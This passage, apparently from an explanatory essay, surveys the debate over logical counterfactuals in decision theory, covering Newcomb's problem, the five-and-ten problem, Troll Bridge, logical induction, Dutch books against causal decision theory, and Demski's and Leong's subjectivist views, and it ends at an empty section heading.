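# Do subjective counterfactuals abandon decision theory's original problem?

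## The problem that counterfactuals were meant to solve

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose among the actions open to it. In most versions, the agent works out how good the outcome would be if it took each action, then takes the action that scores highest. This relies on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were the case, whether or not it is. A decision counterfactual is one about the agent's own possible action, which the agent uses to choose. People use counterfactuals all day without much trouble, but philosophers have never agreed on what makes one correct. The disagreement began to matter in a new way when researchers tried to describe an ideally rational computer program. A program with fixed code and fixed input can give only one output, so it logically cannot take any of the other actions it considers.

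Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that studies the safety of advanced AI systems. In the mid-2010s, its researchers were looking for the correct definition of "what would happen" for such a program. Some theorists later gave up that search and began to regard decision counterfactuals as subjective, which means that agents can hold quite different counterfactuals and all be rational. Critics answer that this moves the original problem without solving it. Whether they are right depends on what the original problem was, and MIRI's papers describe more than one problem that could qualify.

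### Why an agent needs values for actions it will not take

In the textbook picture, an agent has a function that gives the utility of each action (a number for how much it wants the outcome), and it picks the action with the highest utility. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a man playing a video game. He is outside the game, which is a function that returns a picture for any sequence of button presses, so there is a clear answer to what a different press would have done.

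A robot is part of the world it acts on, and its action is one more fact about that world. If it runs a deterministic program, its code and input logically determine what it does. Yet the robot still has to compare actions. To have a reason to pick up a ten-dollar bill rather than a five, it must attach some value to picking up the five, and it needs a way to work out that value even though it will not pick up the five. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) asks how to construct the imagined world in which a deterministic component does what it does not do. Claims about such a world are logical counterfactuals, meaning that their "if" part is logically impossible.

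The difficulty is easy to miss from outside, because a programmer who sees the robot take the five can swap in other code and watch it take the ten. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who imagines this swap has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole in it, and making that division was most of the task. The robot is inside the world and cannot observe the division from there.

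### Newcomb's problem and two readings of "if"

Disagreement about decision counterfactuals is older than the worry about programs. Its standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In one version, an agent faces two boxes and can take the big box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The small box holds $1. The big box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise it is empty. The predictor is right 99 times in 100, the figure that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses for the same problem with larger sums. When the agent chooses, the predictor has already made the prediction and left.

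Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest conditional expectation, which is the value an agent expects on learning that it takes the action. Ordinary conditional probability supplies the numbers:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $0 = $9.90
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $11 + 0.99 × $1 = $1.10

An agent that follows EDT therefore takes the big box alone, and usually leaves with $10.

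Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing actions by what they would cause. The big box is already full or empty, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If *p* is the probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth 10*p* dollars and two-boxing 10*p* + 1, so two-boxing is worth a dollar more whatever *p* is. The usual formal version uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent sets its action directly, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only the action's effects, which do not include the contents of the box. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and the agent usually leaves with $1.

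A CDT agent that knows its own habits puts *p* at about 0.01, so it expects $1.10 from two-boxing, as the EDT agent does. They disagree only about the value of one-boxing, which the CDT agent is not going to do. The causal counterfactual puts that value at 10 cents and the conditional expectation puts it at $9.90, and no experience of two-boxing can show which is right.

Nor does wealth settle it to everyone's satisfaction. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has simply chosen to reward irrational people, and they have a case of their own to press. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Abstaining cannot remove the lesion. An agent that follows EDT in its simple form abstains anyway, because taking up smoking would be bad news about its arteries. (Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey worked out refinements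 of EDT on which the agent smokes, but on those refinements it also two-boxes.)

### The five-and-ten problem

A predictor is not necessary for trouble. Put a $5 bill and a $10 bill on a table and let an agent that cares only about money take one of them. Suppose that the agent knows its own code well enough to know what it will do. If it is certain not to take some action A, then Pr(A) = 0, and the conditional probability of any result B is

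Pr(B | A) = Pr(A & B) / Pr(A) = 0/0,

which has no value. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the division by letting an EDT agent disregard actions of probability zero. The price is that an agent certain of two-boxing will two-box, whatever it knows about the predictor.

A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined but not necessarily sensible. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost sure to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. If it learned that it had taken the better action, it would conclude that it was damaged and pay a lot to be reset. The better action then looks worse because of the cost of the reset, which has nothing to do with the action's merits.

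Another repair is to drop probability and let the agent reason by proof. This is where the best-known failure occurs, and it depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. In plain words: if a formal system of arithmetic can prove that a proof of some sentence P would guarantee the truth of P, then the system can prove P itself. With □X for "X is provable", the theorem reads

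□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P" only for the sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though one might expect a trustworthy system to be able to prove it for every P.

Demski and Garrabrant present the five-and-ten problem as two short programs with access to each other's source code. The universe program returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent program spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns *x*; and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it returns 5. Otherwise, it returns 10. This design seems safe, since taking the five is plainly not better. Let P be the sentence "if the agent returns 5, the universe returns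 5; and if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that the agent searches long enough to find it.
2. In P the five leads to 5 and the ten leads to 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5, as its code requires.
3. The universe then returns 5 as well, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. In formal logic an "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part is true whatever follows the "then", so the second half of P is also true.
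5. Hence a proof of P would guarantee the truth of P. This argument uses nothing beyond the two programs' code, so the agent's proof system can carry it out and prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent's reasoning contains no logical mistake. Because the agent does not return 10, "if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 0" and "if the agent returns 10, the universe returns 10" are both true. But the agent treats the first sentence as a description of what would happen if it took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, or a spurious counterfactual in settings without proofs. Further thought does not correct the error, because the belief leads the agent to refuse the ten, and refusing makes the belief true.

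The result depends partly on the agent's design, in which the agent takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten only by default. An agent that treats the two bills alike and goes through the shortest proofs first takes the ten, because it is very easy to prove that each bill leads to its own face value. But this fix is fragile. If the universe is replaced with a program that behaves identically but is harder to predict, the legitimate proofs become long while the spurious ones stay short.

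A conditional with a false "if" part can also make an action look better than it is. Soares and Fallenstein studied a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first action that provably leads to the outcome at hand. They applied it to a program that always outputs "Low", in a setting where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The program provably never outputs Med, so "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3" has a proof, and the procedure may pick Med as the program's best option. This error doesn't occur when the procedure evaluates its own choice. If there were a proof in arithmetic that the procedure would not select some action, that action would provably lead to the best outcome, and the procedure would select an action that it provably does not select. So, as long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, and the procedure gets the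 best outcome that it can prove an action leads to. This success is limited to worlds in which the agent can prove what its actions lead to.

### Why the nearest possible worlds do not help

Philosophers have long known that counterfactuals differ from the "if … then" of formal logic. On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, a counterfactual is true when, in the nearest possible worlds where its "if" part holds, its "then" part holds too. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the worlds where I strike it and as little else as possible is different.

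The account has a weak point even for ordinary cases. To conclude that a match would have lit if I had struck it, we must hold fixed the oxygen in the room but not the fact that the match stayed unlit. Nelson Goodman asked in 1947 which facts we may hold fixed, and found that the natural answer (those that would still be facts if I had struck the match) is itself a counterfactual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), most theorists now try to escape this circle by appealing to the context of the conversation, but find it hard to say exactly how context determines which facts to hold fixed.

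The account makes every counterfactual with an impossible "if" part true, so these counterfactuals are no help in choosing between options. If no possible world makes the "if" part true, there are no nearest such worlds, so the "then" part trivially holds in all of them. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, shows that this result does not depend on one particular definition. Suppose the truth of a counterfactual depends only on the set of possible worlds where the "if" part is true and the set of those where the "then" part is also true. When the "if" part is impossible, both sets are empty whatever the "then" part is, so all such counterfactuals must have the same truth value. "If A, then A" is always true, even for an impossible A, so all of them are true.

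For the agent that takes the five, "if it returned 10, it would get $10" and "if it returned 10, it would get nothing" are therefore both true. Such conditionals support every ranking of the two bills equally.

People do not talk this way. We would say that if P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the encryption that protects the internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) remark in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that this claim would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. Williamson attributes such impressions to a fallible rule of thumb. He may well be right about English, but a designer of agents needs some relation that separates the two claims about the ten-dollar bill, whatever "would" means. Other philosophers add impossible worlds to the possible ones,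 and then have to say which impossible worlds are near.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the problem is rarer than it looks. "My decision procedure selects the ten" is impossible only if one holds fixed which procedure that is. Most people don't know which procedure they run, so for them this is an ordinary supposition about which procedure it might be. A program that can read its own source code may know which procedure it runs, and Kocurek grants that for such agents it is still an open question how to assign probabilities to logical counterfactuals.

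### What MIRI asked for

Soares and Fallenstein's first aim was to define the best action available to an agent. They wanted a precisely specified process that would identify this action from a description of an environment and the agent within it. Their own proof-based candidate needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. They accepted this because the process was meant to define "best" and would never be run. Their practical argument was that, without a formal account of a good decision, designers have little reason to trust a powerful system's rough methods in untested situations.

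They also argued that designers could not rely on the system to correct a bad notion of "what would happen". A CDT agent able to rewrite itself would make itself one-box against predictors who study it from then on, because its rewriting causes their predictions. But it would keep two-boxing against a predictor who had already copied its original code, and it would be right to do so by its own standards.

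Two years later Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent asks what would happen if the mathematical function it computes had a different output. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has in effect computed the same function, so the prediction changes along with the action, and one-boxing is worth $9.90 while two-boxing is worth $1.10. The lesion doesn't compute the agent's function, so the FDT agent smokes. They argued for FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it end up with more utility. But it is logically impossible for a fixed function to have a different output, and they called the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. Their formula takes as given a graph of how each logical fact bears on everything else, and they described learning such a graph from observation and experiment as perhaps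 the theory's largest open problem.

These papers contain three separate demands. The first is for a definition of the correct counterfactuals, one that makes "it would get $10" right and "it would get nothing" wrong. The second is for a procedure that an agent with limited time and evidence could use to compute them. The third is for a reason to expect that an agent choosing by these counterfactuals will decide well.

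An approach can meet one of these demands and fail the others. The proof-based process is a candidate definition that no machine can compute. FDT comes with an argument that its decisions are good, but the argument assumes a graph that nobody knows how to define or find. People take the ten-dollar bill without any definition, which Yudkowsky and Soares found encouraging because the brain shows that reasonable rules of thumb exist.

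Of the three demands, Soares and Fallenstein trusted the demand for a definition least. They doubted that it was even meaningful to ask which laws of logic fail in an impossible world. A theorist who drops this demand may therefore be giving up on a definition that never existed. The other two demands remain, and Demski and Garrabrant warned in 2019 that calling counterfactuals subjective does not remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do something when they decide and nobody can yet say what it is.

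### Logical inductors

Part of the difficulty comes from an idealization in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth probability 1. An agent that knows its own code must therefore be certain of its output, whereas real reasoners are unsure of many things that follow from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave the first broadly satisfying account of how such uncertainty could work, and much of the later debate about counterfactuals uses its terms.

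Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices in a betting market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on a given day means a probability of 50% that day. A slow deductive process proves more theorems over time. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices, each following a strategy that a computer can work out in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets the prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed one and proved that many other properties follow from this condition. For example, if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large *n*. The inductor also learns patterns among logical facts long before deduction confirms them,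 and its beliefs about its own current beliefs become accurate.

The results hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. It also makes no decisions, but it gives decision theorists a way for a program to be unsure of its own output. An action that the program will not take can then keep a probability above zero while the program deliberates, so the expectation conditional on that action is a number instead of 0/0. The market condition does not ensure that this number is a sensible guide to action, and in a puzzle called Troll Bridge it seems not to be.

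## The case for treating counterfactuals as subjective

In Troll Bridge, an agent can cross a bridge with a troll underneath. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and having the bridge blown up is worth −10. The troll blows it up only if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent, meaning that its standard axioms prove a contradiction. Hardly anyone thinks they do, so the agent should cross. But an agent that chooses by proof stays put, again because of Löb's theorem.

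Suppose the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10 but crosses anyway. Its code lets it cross only if it has also proved that crossing leads to something better. These proofs contradict each other, so arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10. A proof of "crossing leads to −10" would therefore guarantee that the sentence is true, so by Löb's theorem the sentence has a proof. The agent finds this proof and never crosses, even though the bridge was safe.

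An agent that chooses by conditional expectations fails in much the same way if it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski (2021) is troubled that this agent stays off the bridge however small its doubts about arithmetic are. Staying off might be reasonable if those doubts were serious.

Demski's colleague Sam Eisenstat had offered the puzzle as an argument for choosing by counterfactuals that differ from conditional expectations. Demski was unconvinced for a long time because nobody could tell him what the correct counterfactuals were. He gradually realized that Eisenstat did not think a theory had to supply them. This view, subjectivism about counterfactuals, holds that a theory should state only the constraints on counterfactuals and leave the rest to the agent.

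Chris Leong, who has run AI safety programmes in Sydney and writes on the online forum LessWrong, reached a similar-sounding view by a different route. He first argued that people construct counterfactuals, partly by convention, and later that nobody can make sense of counterfactuals without already using them. Someone could accept either of these claims, or Demski's argument, without accepting the others.

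### Learned beliefs under constraints

Demski takes probability theory as his model. Someone trying to invent it would have gone astray by first asking which beliefs are objectively correct in each situation. That question is interesting, and people still argue about which beliefs an ideal reasoner should start from. But the theory could advance without an answer because its founders could state coherence constraints, which are rules that beliefs must satisfy together, whatever their content. For example, the probability of "not A" must be 1 minus the probability of A. A forecaster who gives rain a 20% chance and one who gives it 70% can both obey this rule, but one who gives 70% to rain and 50% to no rain breaks it.

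The standard argument for such rules is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. The incoherent forecaster will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the forecaster has spent $1.20 to get $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to build similar bets against anyone who prices a $1 ticket on a certainty at anything other than $1.

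On Demski's proposal, the search for the right way to take logical counterfactuals was the same kind of false start, and theorists should look for the coherence constraints on counterfactuals instead. (Whether the two cases are alike enough is a matter of dispute.) He begins with a single constraint. Write C(A | B) for "if B were the case, A would be the case". Then

C(A | B) & B → A.

If the agent believes that A would hold if B did, and B does hold, then A must hold too. Suppose an agent believes that it would get nothing if it took the ten-dollar bill. Logic doesn't refute this belief as long as the agent keeps taking the five-dollar bill instead. If the agent takes the ten and finds itself ten dollars richer, the belief is false and the agent must give it up. The agent can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action.

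Demski calls the theory built on this axiom permissive CDT. He uses "CDT" for any theory in which agents choose by counterfactuals distinct from conditional expectations, even if those counterfactuals have nothing to do with physical causes. The theory can include further axioms as long as they leave two-boxing in Newcomb's problem a rational option. The agent always takes the action that looks best by its own counterfactuals.

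Demski does not force the agent to try actions at random. Forced experiments would help it learn, but an agent that tries everything will eventually press a button that destroys the world. He would rather have it experiment only when it judges the information worth the risk. He wants theorems about what such an agent would learn, since they would give people a reason to trust its counterfactuals. So he no longer asks for a definition of the correct counterfactuals, but he still wants some assurance that the agent will decide well.

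The permissive theory handles Troll Bridge easily. The proof against crossing assumes that an agent which has proved "crossing leads to −10" will not cross unless arithmetic is inconsistent. An agent with free-standing counterfactuals can prove this statement and still believe that it would get 10 if it crossed. Its crossing would therefore not imply that arithmetic is inconsistent, so the proof fails.

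### The case against complete permissiveness

Demski sets out the permissive theory but rejects it. His objection goes back to *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (Demski 2018), where he proposed the principle that an agent's counterfactuals should not contain errors that someone could systematically correct. Logical inductors meet a similar standard for ordinary beliefs.

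His example is a rigged game of matching pennies. The agent chooses heads or tails, and an opponent who has seen the choice makes it lose. It always gets 0, but on one natural set of counterfactuals it would have got 1 by choosing the other side. The agent cannot tell beforehand which side it will choose, so it chooses almost at random and expects 1/2 from each. If it could take a guaranteed 1/4 instead of playing, it would still play for the 1/2 that it expects but never gets. The basic axiom permits this because "I would win with heads" is true in exactly the rounds where the agent plays tails, so no round refutes it.

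Eisenstat tended to regard such games as unfair to any agent. Demski thought they showed that the counterfactuals were bad, because an opponent who sees your move will beat you whichever move you make.

An agent in this position is wrong about its prospects but not necessarily incoherent. To show incoherence, Demski (2019), in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, used Death in Damascus, an old puzzle in which Death waits in whichever city he predicted his victim would choose. The agent can stay in Damascus or run. A CDT agent reasons that Death's location is already fixed and that the other city is safe. It ends up staying or running with equal probability, and its chance of surviving either way is 50% according to its counterfactuals but zero according to its conditional probabilities.

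A bookie offers the agent a side bet, to be made in the same act as the choice of city, that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent's counterfactuals give it a 0.5 chance of surviving, so it values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. As soon as it has acted, the bookie offers it half a unit in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent is no longer choosing a city, so it uses its ordinary beliefs. According to those, it is certain to die, so it accepts this offer too. If it survives, the two payments of 3 cancel, and if it dies, neither is made, so it loses half a unit either way.

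Demski has since replaced this with a more general version, which reverses the order of the bets. The version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one can illustrate it. Suppose that a CDT agent thinks there is 1 chance in 10 that it will one-box. The probability that the big box is full is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. Its two estimates of what one-boxing is worth are far apart:

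- by its counterfactuals: 0.108 × $10 = $1.08
- by its conditional expectation: 0.99 × $10 = $9.90

The bookie can now make money.

1. Before the agent chooses, the bookie offers it a contract for 40 cents. If the agent one-boxes, the contract pays it whatever is in the big box, minus $1.08. (If the box is empty, the agent owes the bookie $1.08.) If the agent two-boxes, the contract is void.
2. The agent is not choosing boxes yet, so it prices the contract as it would any other bet, at 0.1 × ($9.90 − $1.08), or about 88 cents. It buys.
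3. While the agent is choosing, the bookie offers to buy the contract back for 20 cents. The agent now goes by its counterfactuals. If it two-boxes, the contract is void. If it one-boxes, it expects $1.08 from the box, so the contract is worth nothing on average. It is better off selling in both cases.
4. The contract is gone, and the agent is 20 cents poorer whichever boxes it takes.

The bookie does not need to know anything the agent doesn't. The same trick works whenever an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for an action it might take, though the terms sometimes have to be reversed.

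A change of mind between the two offers would not justify the agent's trades, because the agent learns nothing in the meantime. Even if it did learn something, an agent that will want to sell the contract back whatever it learns should not have bought it.

### What the Dutch book assumes

The argument applies only to actions that the agent gives some probability of taking, and the bookie can win less as that probability falls. If the agent gave one-boxing a probability of 1 in 100, it would value the contract at just under 10 cents. If it were certain of two-boxing, it would pay nothing for the contract, and the bookie could win nothing. Demski concedes that for such an agent the argument shows only that the two expectations should agree about two-boxing, which no defender of CDT denies.

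This is a large exception, because the original puzzle was about programs that can work out what they will do. Demski answers that realistic agents are usually unsure of their choices. That is plausible, and logical induction gives it some mathematical support, but it means the constraint is weakest for the actions an agent is most certain it won't take. Two agents can therefore settle permanently on different actions, each correctly forecasting the result of its own.

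Whether the loss is certain also depends on where the probability of one-boxing comes from. If the agent will one-box only because a random device sometimes overrides its choice, selling the contract along with its intended action does not affect the cases in which the contract pays, so the agent does not lose for certain. Demski replies with a weaker charge, that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including this one, and still recommends the sale for the one-boxing case.

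The bets must also leave the rest of the situation unchanged. Alex Appel, another researcher on these problems, raised a difficulty in the discussion below *Dutch-Booking CDT*. In one version of the cosmic-ray case, the left path is worth 0 and the right path −10, and the agent would probably go right only if a ray had damaged it, at a further cost of 1,000. The conditional expectation of going right is then about −1,010, while the counterfactual expectation is about −10. But if a bet pays enough to get the agent to go right, going right is a sensible choice and no longer a sign of damage, so the discrepancy the bookie meant to exploit disappears.

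Demski answered by shrinking the stakes until they could not influence the choice of path. In his revised example, the agent loses nine ten-millionths of a unit. The traditional standard counts any sure loss as a failure, however small, but the standard that defines a logical inductor allows small losses and rules out only unlimited ones. Anyone who takes logical induction as the model of rational belief, as Demski does, should therefore count the discrepancy as a failure only if it persists over many decisions.

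An agent that foresaw the resale would refuse the contract. The bookie can avoid this with a device from the Damascus case. It offers the agent 20 cents to take the seller's side of an identical contract, whether or not the agent has bought the first one. Buying now still looks like a good deal, even though the agent knows it will accept the later offer.

These assumptions are no stranger than those of most Dutch books. Oesterheld and Conitzer's journal article *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) reaches a related result. It describes a single choice in which CDT recommends an option that loses money on average, then extends it to a sequence in which the agent is sure to lose. Eisenstat, who had favoured something like the permissive theory, eventually accepted Demski's argument.

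The Dutch book shows that the two expectations should agree, but not which of them should change. In the cosmic-ray case, the conditional expectation seems sillier. Demski appeals to experience. If one-boxing keeps earning an agent more, he thinks it is irrational for the agent to keep believing that it earns less.

### Agreement without identity

Demski wants counterfactual expectations that agree with conditional expectations in practice, without the agent computing one from the other. He calls this restrictive counterfactual decision theory. The simplest way to make the two agree would be to drop counterfactuals and use conditional expectations directly, as EDT does, but that would bring back the Troll Bridge problem.

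This distinction matters in the Troll Bridge problem. If an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both 10, no bookie can exploit it, because the two expectations agree. The Löbian argument starts by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross, arithmetic would still be consistent, and the troll would do nothing. The argument therefore fails, so the agent never finds the proof, and the situation in which its two expectations would differ does not arise.

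The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ, but Demski thinks this would ruin the puzzle. The troll would be punishing everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and EDT followers don't cross, so nobody could cross safely and staying put would be the right choice.

A reader raised a harder objection in the comments on the essay. Counterfactual reasoning presumably follows some rules of inference. If those rules resemble ordinary logic, the troll can make the explosion depend on whether they are consistent, and the same argument then applies to them. Demski replied that his counterfactuals obey too few rules for the argument to work, but he admitted that an agent that came to trust a richer set of rules could become vulnerable to it again. He aimed to make crossing rationally permissible, and he had no proof that refusing to cross is irrational.

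The restrictive theory also needs a reason for the two expectations to agree. Demski expects learning to provide it. If they kept differing about some action, an agent that cared enough about the future would have something to gain by trying the action and finding out, provided that it did not fear irreversible harm. Repeated trials would then bring the two together. For this to work, the constraints must be strong enough to make learned counterfactuals approach learned conditional expectations, yet too weak to let a proof about an action dictate its counterfactual value. (Newcomb's problem shows how hard this is, because the evidence from one-boxing need not change a belief about two-boxing.)

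Demski considered adding axioms to the permissive theory, as well as a new kind of conditional bet that is refunded if its condition turns out false. Traders normally build a conditional bet out of ordinary bets, and a proof that crossing leads to disaster would move the prices of those bets at once. A refundable contract that traders could not break into such parts might keep its price until the agent crossed. Demski described this as a radical break with the usual formula for conditional probability, and he had not worked it out. In 2021, the restrictive theory was a list of properties that a future theory should have.

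### Counterfactuals as constructions and conventions

Leong's argument uses the ship of Theseus rather than bets. Suppose sailors replace every plank of the ship over the years, and someone then builds a second ship out of the old planks. Leong thinks it is a mistake to look to the planks to decide which one is the ship of Theseus. "The ship of Theseus" is a human term, and people can define it in whatever way is most useful.

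He says the same of counterfactuals. Given the exact state of a deterministic universe, an agent can make only one decision. Nothing in the universe corresponds to a decision it did not make, unless other possible worlds are as real as ours, which David Lewis believed but few others do. There is also no fact about what arithmetic would be like if 1 + 1 were 3. People build models in which the agent decides differently or 1 + 1 is 3, and they can build these models in more than one way.

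The statements "the mouse is alive", "the cat is alive" and "the cat is dead" together imply anything in classical logic, including that the mouse is dead. But if we treat them as entries in a list and look up the mouse, we find only that it is alive. Leong suggests that an agent might assign a value to an impossible situation in the same way, by treating it as a data structure and reading only the entries it needs. He acknowledged that he did not yet know why an agent should care about the best of these inconsistent objects.

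Some constructions can still be better than others. Leong gives a special place to what he calls raw counterfactuals, the complete and consistent worlds that fit what an agent knows. He once held that these had to justify every other kind, but he withdrew that claim when he adopted the comparison with the ship. Demski replied that Bayesians who call probability subjective do not mean that people can believe whatever they like, and that the same might be true of counterfactuals. Leong answered that their views were closer than Demski seemed to think.

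A construction that people share can become a convention, and Leong (2019) argues in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* that this has happened in decision theorists' puzzles. His evidence is the wording of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is usually called Omega. If Omega is described as a perfect predictor, readers assume that it would have been right whichever action the agent took. If a reliable source instead tells you that Omega will predict your choice correctly, the guarantee may cover only the choice you actually make.

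The two readings can lead to different answers about what would have happened if a one-boxer had taken both boxes. On the first, the big box would have been empty. On the second, the prediction might have stayed the same, in which case the one-boxer would have received the contents of both.

Small changes in wording can have the same effect. "The first box always contains $1,000" seems to be true whichever option the player chooses, while the same sentence without "always" might describe only what happens to be there. Saying that a box holds either nothing or a million dollars, and that this time it holds the million, suggests that it might have been empty if the player had chosen differently. Anything stated as a rule of the game appears to hold whatever the player does.

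Leong uses these examples against theorists who allow for alternative actions by erasing some of what the agent knows. Either the problem's wording already shows which facts stay fixed, so nothing needs erasing, or the problem is ambiguous and needs clarifying.

He saw that this was a problem, because counterfactuals determine which decisions are good, and it would be very odd if good decisions were a matter of convention. In a later discussion, a commenter who favours EDT pressed the point with the sentence "if Lee Harvey Oswald had not shot Kennedy, America would be richer today". English speakers understand roughly what this means, although nobody has specified exactly what to imagine in place of the shot. The word "chair" is similarly useful despite its vague edges, but using it in the usual way does not commit anyone to sitting down. Likewise, the commenter argued, the conventions for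 talking about Oswald do not determine what anyone should do.

Leong agreed with nearly all of this and said that he had conflated different kinds of counterfactual. But he still thinks the various notions are probably closely related, because they all grow out of a kind of inner simulator that people seem to have, which can represent non-actual situations. He may be right about their origin, but a common origin is not a reason to let the conventions of speech influence choices. Elsewhere he acknowledged a tension between treating counterfactuals as a social construct and using them for planning, and said that he did not fully know how to resolve it.

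The wording examples show that two people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may have different problems in mind, so some disputes may disappear once the wording is clear. But this does not help an agent that meets a real predictor, because nobody has worded the situation for it.

Demski separates the two subjects more sharply. He thinks philosophers such as Stalnaker have mostly studied linguistic counterfactuals, the ones people use in conversation, and that these are conditional probabilities calculated from somebody else's standpoint or from one's own at an earlier time. "If it had rained, we would not have come" makes little sense as a conditional probability for someone who knows that it stayed dry and that they came. It does make sense from their standpoint that morning, when the weather was still uncertain and the trip was unlikely given rain. Where an earlier standpoint does not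 help, Demski imagines a reasonable outsider who knows only the general circumstances. Conversation usually makes clear whose standpoint a speaker means, and when it doesn't, the sentence is ambiguous.

Decision counterfactuals are used instead to rank actions, and Demski does not think his account of conversation helps with these, at least not directly. If he is right, Leong's observations about wording apply mostly to counterfactuals in conversation, and the case for subjective decision counterfactuals has to rest on the analogy with probability and the constraints that go with it.

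### Counterfactuals from the inside

Leong's later argument does concern decisions. He asked why agents do not use crazy counterfactuals, such as the belief that the world would explode if they published an essay. The natural answer is that such agents would do badly. This judgment requires comparing how different agents would fare across a range of possible situations, and someone has to decide which situations to include.

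Suppose a theorist admits only two, the actual world and a world of unicorns and fountains of gold. This seems absurd, and the reason is again that an agent designed for those two worlds would do badly in others. The theorist has excluded the others, however, and can judge the design a success. Each set of possibilities tends to approve the agents built to suit it. Leong concludes that counterfactuals make sense only to someone who is already using them, so any justification of a particular kind of counterfactual will be circular. (He does not consider the circle fatal.)

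Leong compares this with Immanuel Kant's view that the mind imposes basic concepts, such as space and time, on everything it experiences. He thinks possibility is one of these concepts. Unlike Kant, he allows evidence to change the concepts we begin with, as Einstein's theory of relativity changed our ideas of space and time.

This makes counterfactuals subjective in a different sense from Demski's. Two agents could share the same counterfactuals and still be unable to justify them from outside. The argument also does not favour any constraint over another, so it does not determine which bill an agent should take. It does explain why the search for an independent definition kept failing.

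Leong admitted that he had trouble seeing where to go next, but *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2022) takes up an example from the researcher Stephen Casper. Casper imagined someone outside the universe using CDT to decide what code an agent inside it should run, and argued that the best code would follow functional decision theory. Leong read this as a step in reflective equilibrium, the philosopher's practice of adjusting principles and judgments to each other until they fit, even though using CDT to recommend a rival looks self-defeating. We have to start reasoning from some framework, and it may lead us to a better one. He called this a plausible way to handle circular reasoning but was not sure it was the best.

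### Changes of mind up to 2026

Eisenstat made the clearest reversal among the subjectivists, having moved away from the permissive theory before Demski described it in a 2021 essay. Demski opened the essay by calling the problem of counterfactuals mostly settled, apart from some mathematics. When a reader expressed excitement, Demski said he should have put it more modestly. Other readers later asked whether anyone had tried the mathematics, apparently without getting an answer.

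In January 2026 Demski's essay came up again in a comment on "Claude's Constitutional Structure", a LessWrong post about the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the character of its model Claude. The comment, *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct*, takes its title from a line in the post that it disputes. It includes a survey of decision theorists' opinions, compiled by Claude, which lists Demski among those who consider the subject unsolved. The survey cites his 2018 remark that there may be no correct counterfactuals and his 2021 admission that he had not yet constructed a way out. Both quotations are consistent with subjectivism. No later revision by Demski, Eisenstat or Leong has come to light, nor has a finished version of the restrictive theory.

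## The objection that the problem has only been moved

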